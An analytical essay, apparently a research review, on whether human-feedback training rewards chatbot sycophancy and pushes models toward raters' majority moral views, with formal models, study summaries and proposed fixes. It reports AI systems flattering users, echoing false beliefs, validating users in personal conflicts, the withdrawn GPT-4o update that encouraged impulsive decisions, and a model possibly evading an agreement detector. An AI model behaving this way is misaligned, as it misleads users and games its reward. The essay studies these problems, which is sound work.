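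P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much people's choices depend on its feature, and σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. If the answers differ in only one feature and its α is 0.24, about the size of the largest effects, people choose the answer with more of that feature 56% of the time. The Bayesian regression used a prior under which each α was probably close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive.

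The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it hadn't seen, about as well as a much larger reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone predicted choices better in some versions of the analysis. People also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal.

This is evidence that raters reward agreement with users, but the measure of agreement was broad. GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". If a user says she is a vegetarian and asks for recipes, an answer without meat matches her preferences, and a rater should choose it. The regression can't separate this kind of agreement from agreement with a false belief, such as that the earth is flat.

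In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues used only cases where the user was wrong, drawing on 266 misconceptions, such as that Georgia grows more peaches than any other U.S. state. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that convincingly agreed with the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. The crowdworkers weren't the users who held the misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize.

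The reward model used to train Claude 2 also usually scored a correction with an explanation above a sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, it scored the sycophantic answer higher 95% of the time. That figure is high partly because the researchers had picked the sycophantic answers from thousands of attempts.

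A crowdworker who thinks Georgia grows the most peaches will choose the wrong answer because *she* agrees with it, whatever the user thinks. A crowdworker who doesn't know which state grows the most may choose the more persuasive answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't report what the crowdworkers believed, so we can't tell from the choices how often each of these happened.

### Separating warranted agreement from flattery

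Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tried to fix the problem of the vegetarian recipes. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they count agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to grade tens of thousands of answers by this rule.

The grader first labels each claim the user makes:

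| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | Accurate and well supported |
| Partially valid | True in part, but missing an important qualification |
| Invalid | Factually incorrect |
| Unsupported | Could have evidence behind it, but doesn't |
| Contested | Evidence on both sides, and reasonable people disagree |
| Religious or value-based | Rests on faith or a moral framework, so evidence can't settle it |
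| Unverifiable | About the user's own experience |

It then scores how agreeable the answer is, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation, with a neutral reply at 3, and combines the label and the type of reply to decide whether the agreement was inappropriate. An answer can count as agreeing without stating that the user is right. In one example, a user asks how vaccines cause autism and gets the answer that the science is complex and still debated. The researchers classed this as implicit agreement because it treats a settled question as open.

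To check the grader, three of the researchers judged 299 answers, first separately and then after discussing the cases they disagreed on. The grader matched the majority's verdict on 275 of them, or 92%. In the other 24, it labeled the answer inappropriately agreeable when most of the researchers didn't. It also matched experts' verdicts on 92 of 99 other cases that the researchers had kept out of its instructions.

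These checks suggest that the final verdict on an answer is reliable, but they don't separately test whether the grader labels claims correctly. Its scores for agreeableness also look noisy. Two other AI models graded the same pairs, and they matched its choice of the more agreeable answer, or its finding of a tie, only 54% and 61% of the time. Random errors would make any real preference for agreeable answers look smaller than it is, but systematic errors could make it look larger. For example, if the grader scores a warm tone as agreement and raters like warm answers, raters will seem to like agreement more than they do.

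### How much raters prefer agreeable answers

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measure the preference for agreeable answers as the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. In the HH-RLHF dataset, these shares were 35.5% and 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The remaining 39.6% of pairs were ties. The table gives the gap for all pairs and for some kinds of claim.

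| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps depend partly on how many pairs are tied, and almost 70% of the pairs in Community Alignment were tied. Among the pairs that were not tied, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. With the two other graders, the gap was also positive in every dataset and again smallest in Community Alignment.

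Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters had a weak preference for agreeable AI answers, which varied a lot between datasets and was often largest where the user was right. The preference almost vanished when they counted only inappropriate agreement. In 10.9% of Chatbot Arena pairs, people chose an inappropriately agreeable answer over one that wasn't, and in 8.8% they did the reverse. In Community Alignment, the figures were 6.6% and 6.5%. These results don't fit the common suspicion that human feedback teaches AI systems to flatter users because raters generally like agreement. The researchers reason that if raters did, they would prefer agreeable answers across the board, including when the user is wrong.

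Raters also tended to avoid answers that wrongly challenged the user. Some of their apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a reasonable dislike of answers that contradict users who are right.

This is a good argument against the claim that raters reward flattery everywhere, but the results for moral claims on Chatbot Arena don't fit it well. The gap there was 14.2 points when users made valid factual claims, 19.6 when they made contested moral claims, and 23.4 when a moral discussion involved an invalid claim. Users seem to have rewarded agreement most where it was least clearly appropriate. They were also voting on answers to their own questions, so if they meant what they claimed, they were rewarding agreement with their own views.

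The precision of these moral figures is hard to judge because Bhattacharjee and colleagues report only that each one comes from more than 100 pairs. With about 100 pairs, half of them ties, chance alone could move a gap by roughly 13 points in either direction. The gap of 23.4 would still be clearly above zero, but the gaps of 3.4 and −2.3 could easily be noise.

It is also unclear why the datasets differ. Language doesn't seem to be the reason, because the gap in Community Alignment is just as small (+0.7) when the researchers include only English. They suggest that the task matters. People voting on Chatbot Arena may pick the answer they personally like, whereas people working on a project about diverse values may think more about how an assistant ought to respond. Chatbot Arena also has the largest share of users who seem defensive or want validation, and raters generally preferred agreeable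 answers more strongly with these users. When such users made contested claims, the gap was 18.8 points on Chatbot Arena and 19.5 in HH-RLHF, but still only 6.2 in Community Alignment.

### What the moral labels leave open

A conversation can be labeled "Invalid, moral" even if the false claim in it isn't a moral one. The grader calls a claim invalid if it is factually incorrect, and each conversation takes the worst label that any of its claims received. Conversations on Chatbot Arena contained about 2.5 claims on average, and a conversation could count as both moral and factual.

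Suppose Carl writes that opponents of the death penalty don't care about victims, and that murders always increase when a state abolishes it. The second claim is false, so the whole conversation can count as both invalid and moral. If he then prefers an answer that agrees with him, he may be rewarding it for supporting his moral judgment, his false claim about murders, or both. The 23.4-point gap could therefore come largely from ordinary factual mistakes people made while discussing morals.

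The line between "contested" and "value-based" is also disputable. The claim that abortion is wrong could go in either category, since reasonable people disagree about it and do so because of their moral frameworks. If the grader usually calls such claims value-based, the contested moral claims will mostly be those with a factual side, such as the claim that spanking harms children. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a separate figure for value-based moral claims only for American raters in Community Alignment. The gap was −0.7 points across 138 pairs, which are too few to tell whether raters have a preference.

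The category of a claim determines what a good answer is. For a value-based claim, the researchers want the assistant to engage respectfully without endorsing or challenging it. Someone who thinks abortion is plainly permissible, or plainly murder, might reasonably say that an assistant should take a side. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't measure sycophancy on questions of advice, taste or values that have no reference answer. Their results therefore can't show how much raters favor agreement on the moral questions where they have the least to check an answer against.

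### Ratings of personal advice

Many people ask chatbots about quarrels with family and friends, where there is often no reference answer either. *ELEPHANT* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but the study found no difference in how often the answers accepted the user's framing of the situation. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the version published in 2026 covers four datasets and again finds only small differences.

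Accepting a user's framing is closer to agreeing with an argument than offering sympathy is. An answer can offer sympathy over a painful quarrel and still tell the user that they caused it. So these raters may have liked kindness more than agreement, although both could come from the same wish to please.

Experiments can test this more directly, because researchers decide which answer each person gets. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone who had described a quarrel on Reddit, where other users had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the person's side or agreed with those users. In the third, 800 participants talked to either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot about a conflict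 from their own lives.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality. In an earlier version of the paper that covers two of the experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) put the difference at 9% in each, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants were also 13% more willing to use the sycophantic system again. In the Reddit experiments, the user disagreed with most Reddit users, and participants rated replies higher when they took the user's side.

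Half a point is a small gap given how different the chatbots were. In the live experiment, the researchers told one to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Neither was neutral, so the gap may reflect both higher ratings for approval and lower ratings for condemnation. People who have just described a painful conflict might mark down a chatbot instructed to blame them, even if they'd be happy with one that weighed both sides.

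A reply can also approve of a user while disagreeing with her. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who says "I think I did something wrong" and is told that she did what was right for her. This contradicts her belief but still flatters her. Some participants in the live experiment may have arrived thinking they were at fault, as the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts. The researchers asked participants how right they thought they had been only after the conversation, so nobody can tell from these answers whether people preferred a chatbot that agreed with them or one that approved of their conduct.

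The sycophantic replies also changed what people thought. Participants who got them rated themselves as more in the right than other participants did, by 25% in the live experiment and by 43% and 62% in the other two. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends. When a study measures opinions after people read an answer, it is therefore hard to tell whether they rated the answer highly because they already agreed with it or agreed with it because it persuaded them.

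The two groups in the live experiment were about equally likely to describe their chatbot as objective, fair or free from bias. If raters think an answer is fair because it agrees with them, asking them to choose the fairer answer won't stop them from rewarding agreement.

### Measuring the raters' opinions first

None of these studies compares people's ratings with what they believed before they read the answers. To separate the three kinds of match on moral questions, researchers would need to ask raters for their opinions first. Ideally, they would ask some weeks earlier and among many other questions, as Edwards and Smith did, so that raters don't feel they have to make their ratings consistent with the opinions they gave.

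The raters would then choose between two equally good answers to a request, one for each conclusion. In some versions of the request, the user supports abolishing the death penalty, and in others he opposes it. The table shows which answer Ruth, who favors abolition, and Carl, who opposes it, would tend to choose if raters favored only one kind of match. It assumes that most raters share Ruth's opinion.

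| Raters favor answers that match | Ruth, user for abolition | Ruth, user against | Carl, user for abolition | Carl, user against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own belief | For | For | Against | Against |
| The user's belief | For | Against | For | Against |
| The majority's belief | For | For | For | For |

Real raters would probably show some of each, so researchers would estimate the size of all three effects instead of looking for one pattern. They would also need several issues on which majorities favor different sides, because with only one issue, a general preference for the majority's view would look the same as better arguments for abolition. A version in which the user gives no opinion would show how raters judge answers when there is no user opinion to agree with.

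Making the answers equally good is the hard part, because the experts judging them may share an opinion on a moral question. One solution is to have equal numbers of supporters and opponents rate the arguments beforehand. Suppose supporters of abolition give an argument for abolition a 6 and opponents give it a 3. Its average is 4.5, so researchers can pair it with an argument against abolition that gets a 3 from supporters and a 6 from opponents. A different group of people would then do the main experiment. Adding a weaker version of each argument would show whether raters choose a bad answer they agree with over a good one they don't. Deans-Browne and Singmann's results for human-written arguments suggest some would.

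Researchers could also ask half the raters to choose the "better answer" and the other half to choose the "better-argued answer". Comparing the two groups would show whether a company could reduce the agreement effect by asking a more precise question.

The results wouldn't prove that any rater had made a mistake, since Ruth may choose the answer for abolition because she accepts its premises. But a reward model would be trained on the same choice whether or not she had a good reason for it.

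## How biased ratings could train a model to favor prevailing views

The argument that biased ratings could make a chatbot favor the opinion of most raters has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Raters score a moral argument higher when they accept its conclusion.
2. The reward model learns from their choices to score answers with that conclusion higher.
3. Training makes the chatbot favor the conclusion more strongly than the raters did.
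4. On many moral questions, most raters are on the same side.
5. So the chatbot favors the *prevailing view*, the opinion held by most of the people whose ratings the company uses.

The argument isn't valid as it stands, because something else in training could push the chatbot the other way. Some of its premises also have much better evidence than others. Experiments on human-written arguments support the claim about raters well, but the claim is partly an extrapolation for AI answers, because the studies of preference data didn't ask raters for their own opinions.

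### From raters' choices to the chatbot's answers

Developers commonly fit reward models with the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that turns the results of paired comparisons into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then:

P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ converts the gap between the scores into a probability. A gap of 0 means raters choose each answer half the time, and a gap of 1 means they choose A 73% of the time. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose A, and its unit is the *logit*.

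The developers then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores, but penalize it for moving too far from the *base model*, the version they started with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the ideal result of this compromise:

new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

The number β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores. When there are only two answers, the formula becomes:

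odds after training = odds before × exp(β × reward gap)

This has the same form as Bayes' theorem, with the exponential in place of the likelihood ratio. In effect, training treats the raters' preference as evidence for an answer, and β sets how many times it counts that evidence.

### Two equally good arguments

Suppose 70% of raters favor abolition and 30% oppose it. They compare two equally good answers, one arguing for each side, and agreement is worth 1 logit to every rater. Ruth and those who share her opinion therefore choose the abolition answer 73% of the time, and Carl's side chooses it 27% of the time. Over the whole pool, it wins:

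0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.59

Odds of 59 to 41 correspond to a reward gap of 0.37. If the base model was equally likely to argue for either side and β is 5, the odds after training are about 6.5 to 1, so the chatbot argues for abolition 87% of the time.

The table varies the pool and the quality of the arguments. The last column assumes an even base model and a β of 5.

| Raters for abolition | Better argument | Abolition answer wins | Reward gap | Share of answers for abolition after training |
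|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | Equal | 55% | 0.185 | 72% |
| 70% | Equal | 59% | 0.374 | 87% |
| 90% | Equal | 68% | 0.776 | 98% |
| 70% | Against, by 0.3 logits | 53% | 0.128 | 65% |
| 70% | Against, by 1 logit | 39% | −0.465 | 9% |

When the argument against abolition is 0.3 logits better, a rater with no opinion would choose it 57% of the time, but the chatbot still argues for abolition in nearly two thirds of its answers. If raters had judged quality alone, it would have done so in only 18%. The argument against abolition has to be about 0.45 logits better for the chatbot to argue each side equally often. If the difference in quality is larger than that, the chatbot argues against abolition more often, and training amplifies the better argument's advantage.

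The 1 logit is only for illustration, as nobody has measured how strongly raters of AI answers favor those they agree with. If the effect were 0.24 logits, about the size of the largest effects that Sharma and colleagues found for any feature of an answer, the share in the 70% row would be 62% instead of 87%. The value of β is also arbitrary. The example assumes that raters ignore the user's opinion, the company has unlimited data, and training reaches its ideal result.

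Real chatbots also choose among far more than two answers. With that many options, a single set of scores can't exactly reproduce the combined choices of raters who want different things. Shapira and colleagues show that the scores will still favor agreement on average if the raters' preference for it is large compared with the resulting error.

### Why a confident base model shifts little

The formula also covers features that many answers share, such as arguing for abolition. Shapira and colleagues prove that for any such feature g:

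change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) ÷ Z

The covariance measures how strongly the feature is associated with higher rewards. Both the covariance and Z, the average of exp(β × reward), are calculated over the base model's answers. Training makes a feature more common if it tends to occur with high rewards and less common if it tends to occur with low ones.

Raters can't do much to make an answer common if the base model almost never writes it. If g is 1 for answers that argue for abolition and 0 for the rest, the covariance contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the share of the base model's answers that argue for abolition. This factor is 0.25 when p is one half and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. If p were 1%, the training in the example would raise the share to 6%, a rise of 5 points instead of 37.

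A base model's confidence protects it only from moderate pressure, though. If β were 15, the same 1% would become 73%. Base models are also probably less confident about moral questions than about the capital of France, since people have written a great deal on both sides of issues like the death penalty. If so, they have less of this protection on moral questions.

Shapira and colleagues apply their theorem to sycophancy, where g indicates whether an answer agrees with the user's false belief. They stress that sycophancy favors whatever the user thinks, not one side of a debate. The theorem applies equally well if g instead indicates agreement with the prevailing view, but it doesn't establish that reward models favor that view.

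Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters may reward agreement with the user because they share the user's misconception. They therefore conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the same people write the requests and rate the answers, and that using separate raters would reduce it. But separate raters wouldn't remove a lean toward the prevailing view. Ruth would still prefer answers that favor abolition, though her preference would no longer match the user's.

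### Whether reward models learn opinions

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared the scores of seven public reward models with Americans' answers to 493 survey questions. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population of respondents, and measured how closely those percentages matched the answers of 60 demographic groups.

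The models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. If their leanings were unrelated, each group should have come out about equally well on average. The best match was with people from the American South who had less formal education. Elle also told the models whose preferences to favor, but found no evidence that this could steer them away from their biases.

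So reward models' scores do favor some opinions, and different models favor some of the same ones. It is less clear that these preferences came from raters, because Elle had no data on what the raters believed. Reward models start out as language models, so the preferences could have come from the text those models were trained on. The method itself may also favor some groups. If a reward model gives all the answers to a question similar scores, its percentages will be nearly even, and the best match will be whichever group is most divided.

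Even a clear preference among raters may not give agreeable answers a higher average score. Suppose that nine of ten answers arguing for abolition each beat an answer against it 60% of the time, but the tenth is crudely insulting and wins only 1%. The nine each have a reward gap of 0.41 and the tenth has one of −4.6, so the average is slightly negative. Very weak training would make the chatbot argue for abolition a little less. Stronger training would reverse this, because the chatbot would stop giving the insulting answer and give the nine good ones much more often. To predict what training will do, a developer has to look at the best-scoring answers as well as the average.

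### Whether training amplifies the preference

Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept only the highest-scoring one. As the chatbot wrote more answers per question, the one they kept was sycophantic more often on questions where the agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the others.

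This supports the claim about amplification, but it also means that on most questions the reward pushed toward the truth. Sharma and colleagues had found similarly mixed results with the reward model for Claude 2. During training, the chatbot increasingly praised work that users liked and repeated their mistakes. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was already present before this stage of training, so raters' choices during that stage can't have been the only cause.

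In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

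Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because it scored well on standard tests and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The user trials measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in the reward, and a test of this sort can't detect a bias that its own raters have.

The case is good evidence that ordinary feedback can change a major product within one update. It is weaker evidence about causes, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The case also concerns agreement with individual users, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model moved toward majority opinion on moral questions.

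**Automated judges.** Companies can also replace human raters with a language model that scores answers against written criteria, called a *rubric*. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether such judges can make the models they train sycophantic. They picked 20 values, out of 3,602, that were especially likely to make a judge favor agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, another model, Claude Opus, wrote one rubric that emphasized it and one that emphasized its opposite. Its instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

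The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately on each rubric for 1,000 steps. Models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, compared with 36.93% for models trained on the opposites and 37.89% for models trained with a neutral judge. The 2.95-point gap between the values and their opposites is small, but it appeared for all 20 values and was still growing, up from 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500.

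The researchers chose values that they expected to cause problems, so the result shows that the bias can occur but doesn't measure how often. With 20 values picked at random, some of the gaps were in the opposite direction. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that taking people out of the process removes the bias, because a judge that applies a rubric passes on whatever the rubric rewards.

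### What raters believe

The premise that most raters are on the same side is almost trivial for a single question, since it holds unless they split exactly in half. The size of the majorities matters more, as does whether they fall on the same political side across questions.

Small samples of recruited participants can lean one way politically. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) describes 100 people who took a test of economic and social attitudes. The researchers grouped them by whether they accepted or rejected two moral theories, and all four groups were, on average, economically left and socially libertarian. The language models in the study mostly fell in that quadrant too. But individual participants may have differed widely from these averages, and they weren't rating answers to train a chatbot.

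*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey that found more variety. It covered 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples that matched each country's population. Participants chose among answers to everyday requests. The answers differed in whether they favored traditional or secular values, and security or self-expression. In every country the typical person was close to the middle, with substantial numbers on each side. A company that recruited raters this way would probably have fewer lopsided majorities than one that hired whoever was available, at least on these broad values.

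Varying the raters' age and nationality may not be enough. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, chose the better of two actions in various situations. All the demographic groups that the researchers recorded were about equally likely to choose actions that showed a particular trait. The situations weren't moral controversies, but the result shows that people of different ages can give similar ratings.

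Some raters may have no opinion for a reward model to learn. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an answer on the spot, especially to questions about values. Random answers would only shrink the reward gap, but in the two datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, inconsistent raters leaned in a particular direction. Excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict about harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts. The prevailing view among raters can therefore depend on which raters the company counts.

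None of these studies reports the moral opinions of the raters who train the leading commercial chatbots. That is the biggest gap in the evidence for the argument, and the companies could fill it by giving their raters an anonymous questionnaire.

### Whose views current models favor

Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression, which the researchers estimate matches the preferences of only 41% of people. If chatbots favored the views of the general public, their answers should have been near the middle of the range the researchers measured. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and security-minded answers.

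This counts against a simple version of the conclusion, that chatbots repeat what most people think. They may still repeat what most of their raters think, since the raters may be unlike the public. The lean could also come from the text that the base models learned from, or from the companies' decisions about how a chatbot should behave.

Zhang and colleagues identify a further cause that doesn't require raters to be biased. Raters can choose only among the answers they see, and a language model usually writes those answers. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four contained no answer with traditional values, or none that put security first, so a rater who would have preferred such an answer couldn't choose one. The base model's confidence, which makes it harder to push toward the majority, also makes it harder to correct when its own answers are lopsided.

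The user's opinion can matter more than either. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that models' answers to political questions shift toward the user's stated ideology, which has a larger effect than any other detail in the user's biography. If Carl mentions that he is a conservative, he may never notice that a chatbot leans toward abolition. A lean toward the prevailing view would be easiest to see in answers to people who reveal nothing about themselves.

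### An agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief:

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement

They derive the smallest λ that stops training from making agreement more common than in the base model, and prove that no other fix with this effect changes the trained model less. They haven't trained a chatbot using this fix, but they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy.

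Developers could adapt the penalty to the prevailing view. In the example with two equally good arguments, subtracting 0.37 from answers for abolition would bring their share back to 50%. But when the argument against abolition is 0.3 logits better, the formula gives a penalty of only 0.13, and the share again returns to 50%. Raters who judged only quality would have brought it down to 18%. The penalty stops the bias from growing, but it doesn't give the better argument the credit it deserves or change the base model's own lean.

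Penalizing agreement also requires someone to decide which answers to penalize. For factual questions, developers can penalize agreement with users who are wrong. For moral questions, they have no agreed list of wrong opinions, so they would have to penalize the prevailing view simply for being popular. The penalty also relies on a program that detects agreement, which a chatbot may learn to evade. For example, it could stop saying that abolition is right and instead leave out the best points against abolition.

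### Broader pools of raters

Recruiting a more representative pool of raters wouldn't necessarily help. If 70% of the public favors abolition, a representative pool produces the same reward gap as before. The gap disappears only if the company gives the two sides equal weight, whatever their numbers. Equal weighting is defensible for the death penalty, but few people would want it for the claim that the earth is flat, so someone has to decide which questions to treat this way.

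A broader pool of raters helps more when the raters also see a wider choice of answers. Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values. The share of sets that contained at least one answer with traditional values rose from 15% to 60%. This request to one model worked better than collecting ordinary answers from 21 models. It can give raters a good argument against abolition to choose, but they may still not choose it.

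Another option is to adapt answers to each user instead of offering everyone the same chatbot, but this risks replacing the majority's bias with the user's. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points on average, and it rose in all 14 models they tested. They also suggest checking which kinds of claim the preference data contain and giving less weight to those where raters reward inappropriate agreement.

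### Written rules

A company can also write down how the chatbot should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such a document, which the company uses to train and test its models. If a rule requires answers to contested questions to give the best case for each side, raters can check whether they do. Ruth's opinion then has less influence than when she picks the answer she likes better, because she is judging a narrower question.

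Many people seem to want rules like this. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people from 19 countries wrote and rated criteria for answers to sensitive questions. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, the highest-rated criteria were that an answer should give evidence from real trials and argue both sides thoroughly. But people's criteria were an imperfect guide to the answers they chose. A score based on the criteria predicted which of two new answers a person would prefer only a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

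Involving the public in writing the rules may reduce some biases. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compared a model trained on principles from members of the public with one trained on a developer's principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on other tests. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of over 1,000 people, who largely agreed with the company's Model Spec. OpenAI changed some of the rules they disagreed with.

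But majorities can dominate rules as easily as ratings. Hitzig and colleagues made a short version of their criteria by keeping up to four popular, compatible ones per question, and they acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants. Someone also has to interpret the rules, and the experiment with automated judges shows how "be supportive" can turn into "don't contradict the user". Still, Carl can read a written rule and object to it, which he can't do with a number inside a reward model.

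### When the prevailing view is correct

Someone could defend this kind of training even if it favors the majority, because the majority may be right. Most people think slavery is wrong, and hardly anyone would want a chatbot that gave both sides equal time. Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785, also offers a mathematical case for trusting majorities. For example, if 101 people each have an independent 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

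Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that people are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently. Raters who grew up with the same customs will tend to make the same moral mistakes, so a thousand of them may be little better than one. Bentham wrote his essay against punishing sex between men at about the same time as Condorcet's work. A chatbot trained on the ratings of his contemporaries would almost always have argued for keeping it a crime. Nobody could have shown from the ratings alone that the training had gone wrong, because there was no agreed outcome to check moral judgments against.

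Even when the majority is right, its arguments shouldn't be rewarded just for reaching the right conclusion. If abolition is right, the abolition argument that Ruth rates highly may still be bad, and a chatbot that learns from her rating will repeat it to people who are still deciding. Carl might also ask for the strongest case against his own view and get a poor argument that happened to please the raters.

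Training can also make a divided question look settled. In the worked example, 70% of raters favored abolition, but 87% of the answers argued for it. Someone who asked the chatbot and then two friends who had also used it might think that three sources agreed, when all three views came from the chatbot. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. Some people who read such answers will later become raters, and if the chatbot has persuaded them, the next reward model will learn from a larger majority.
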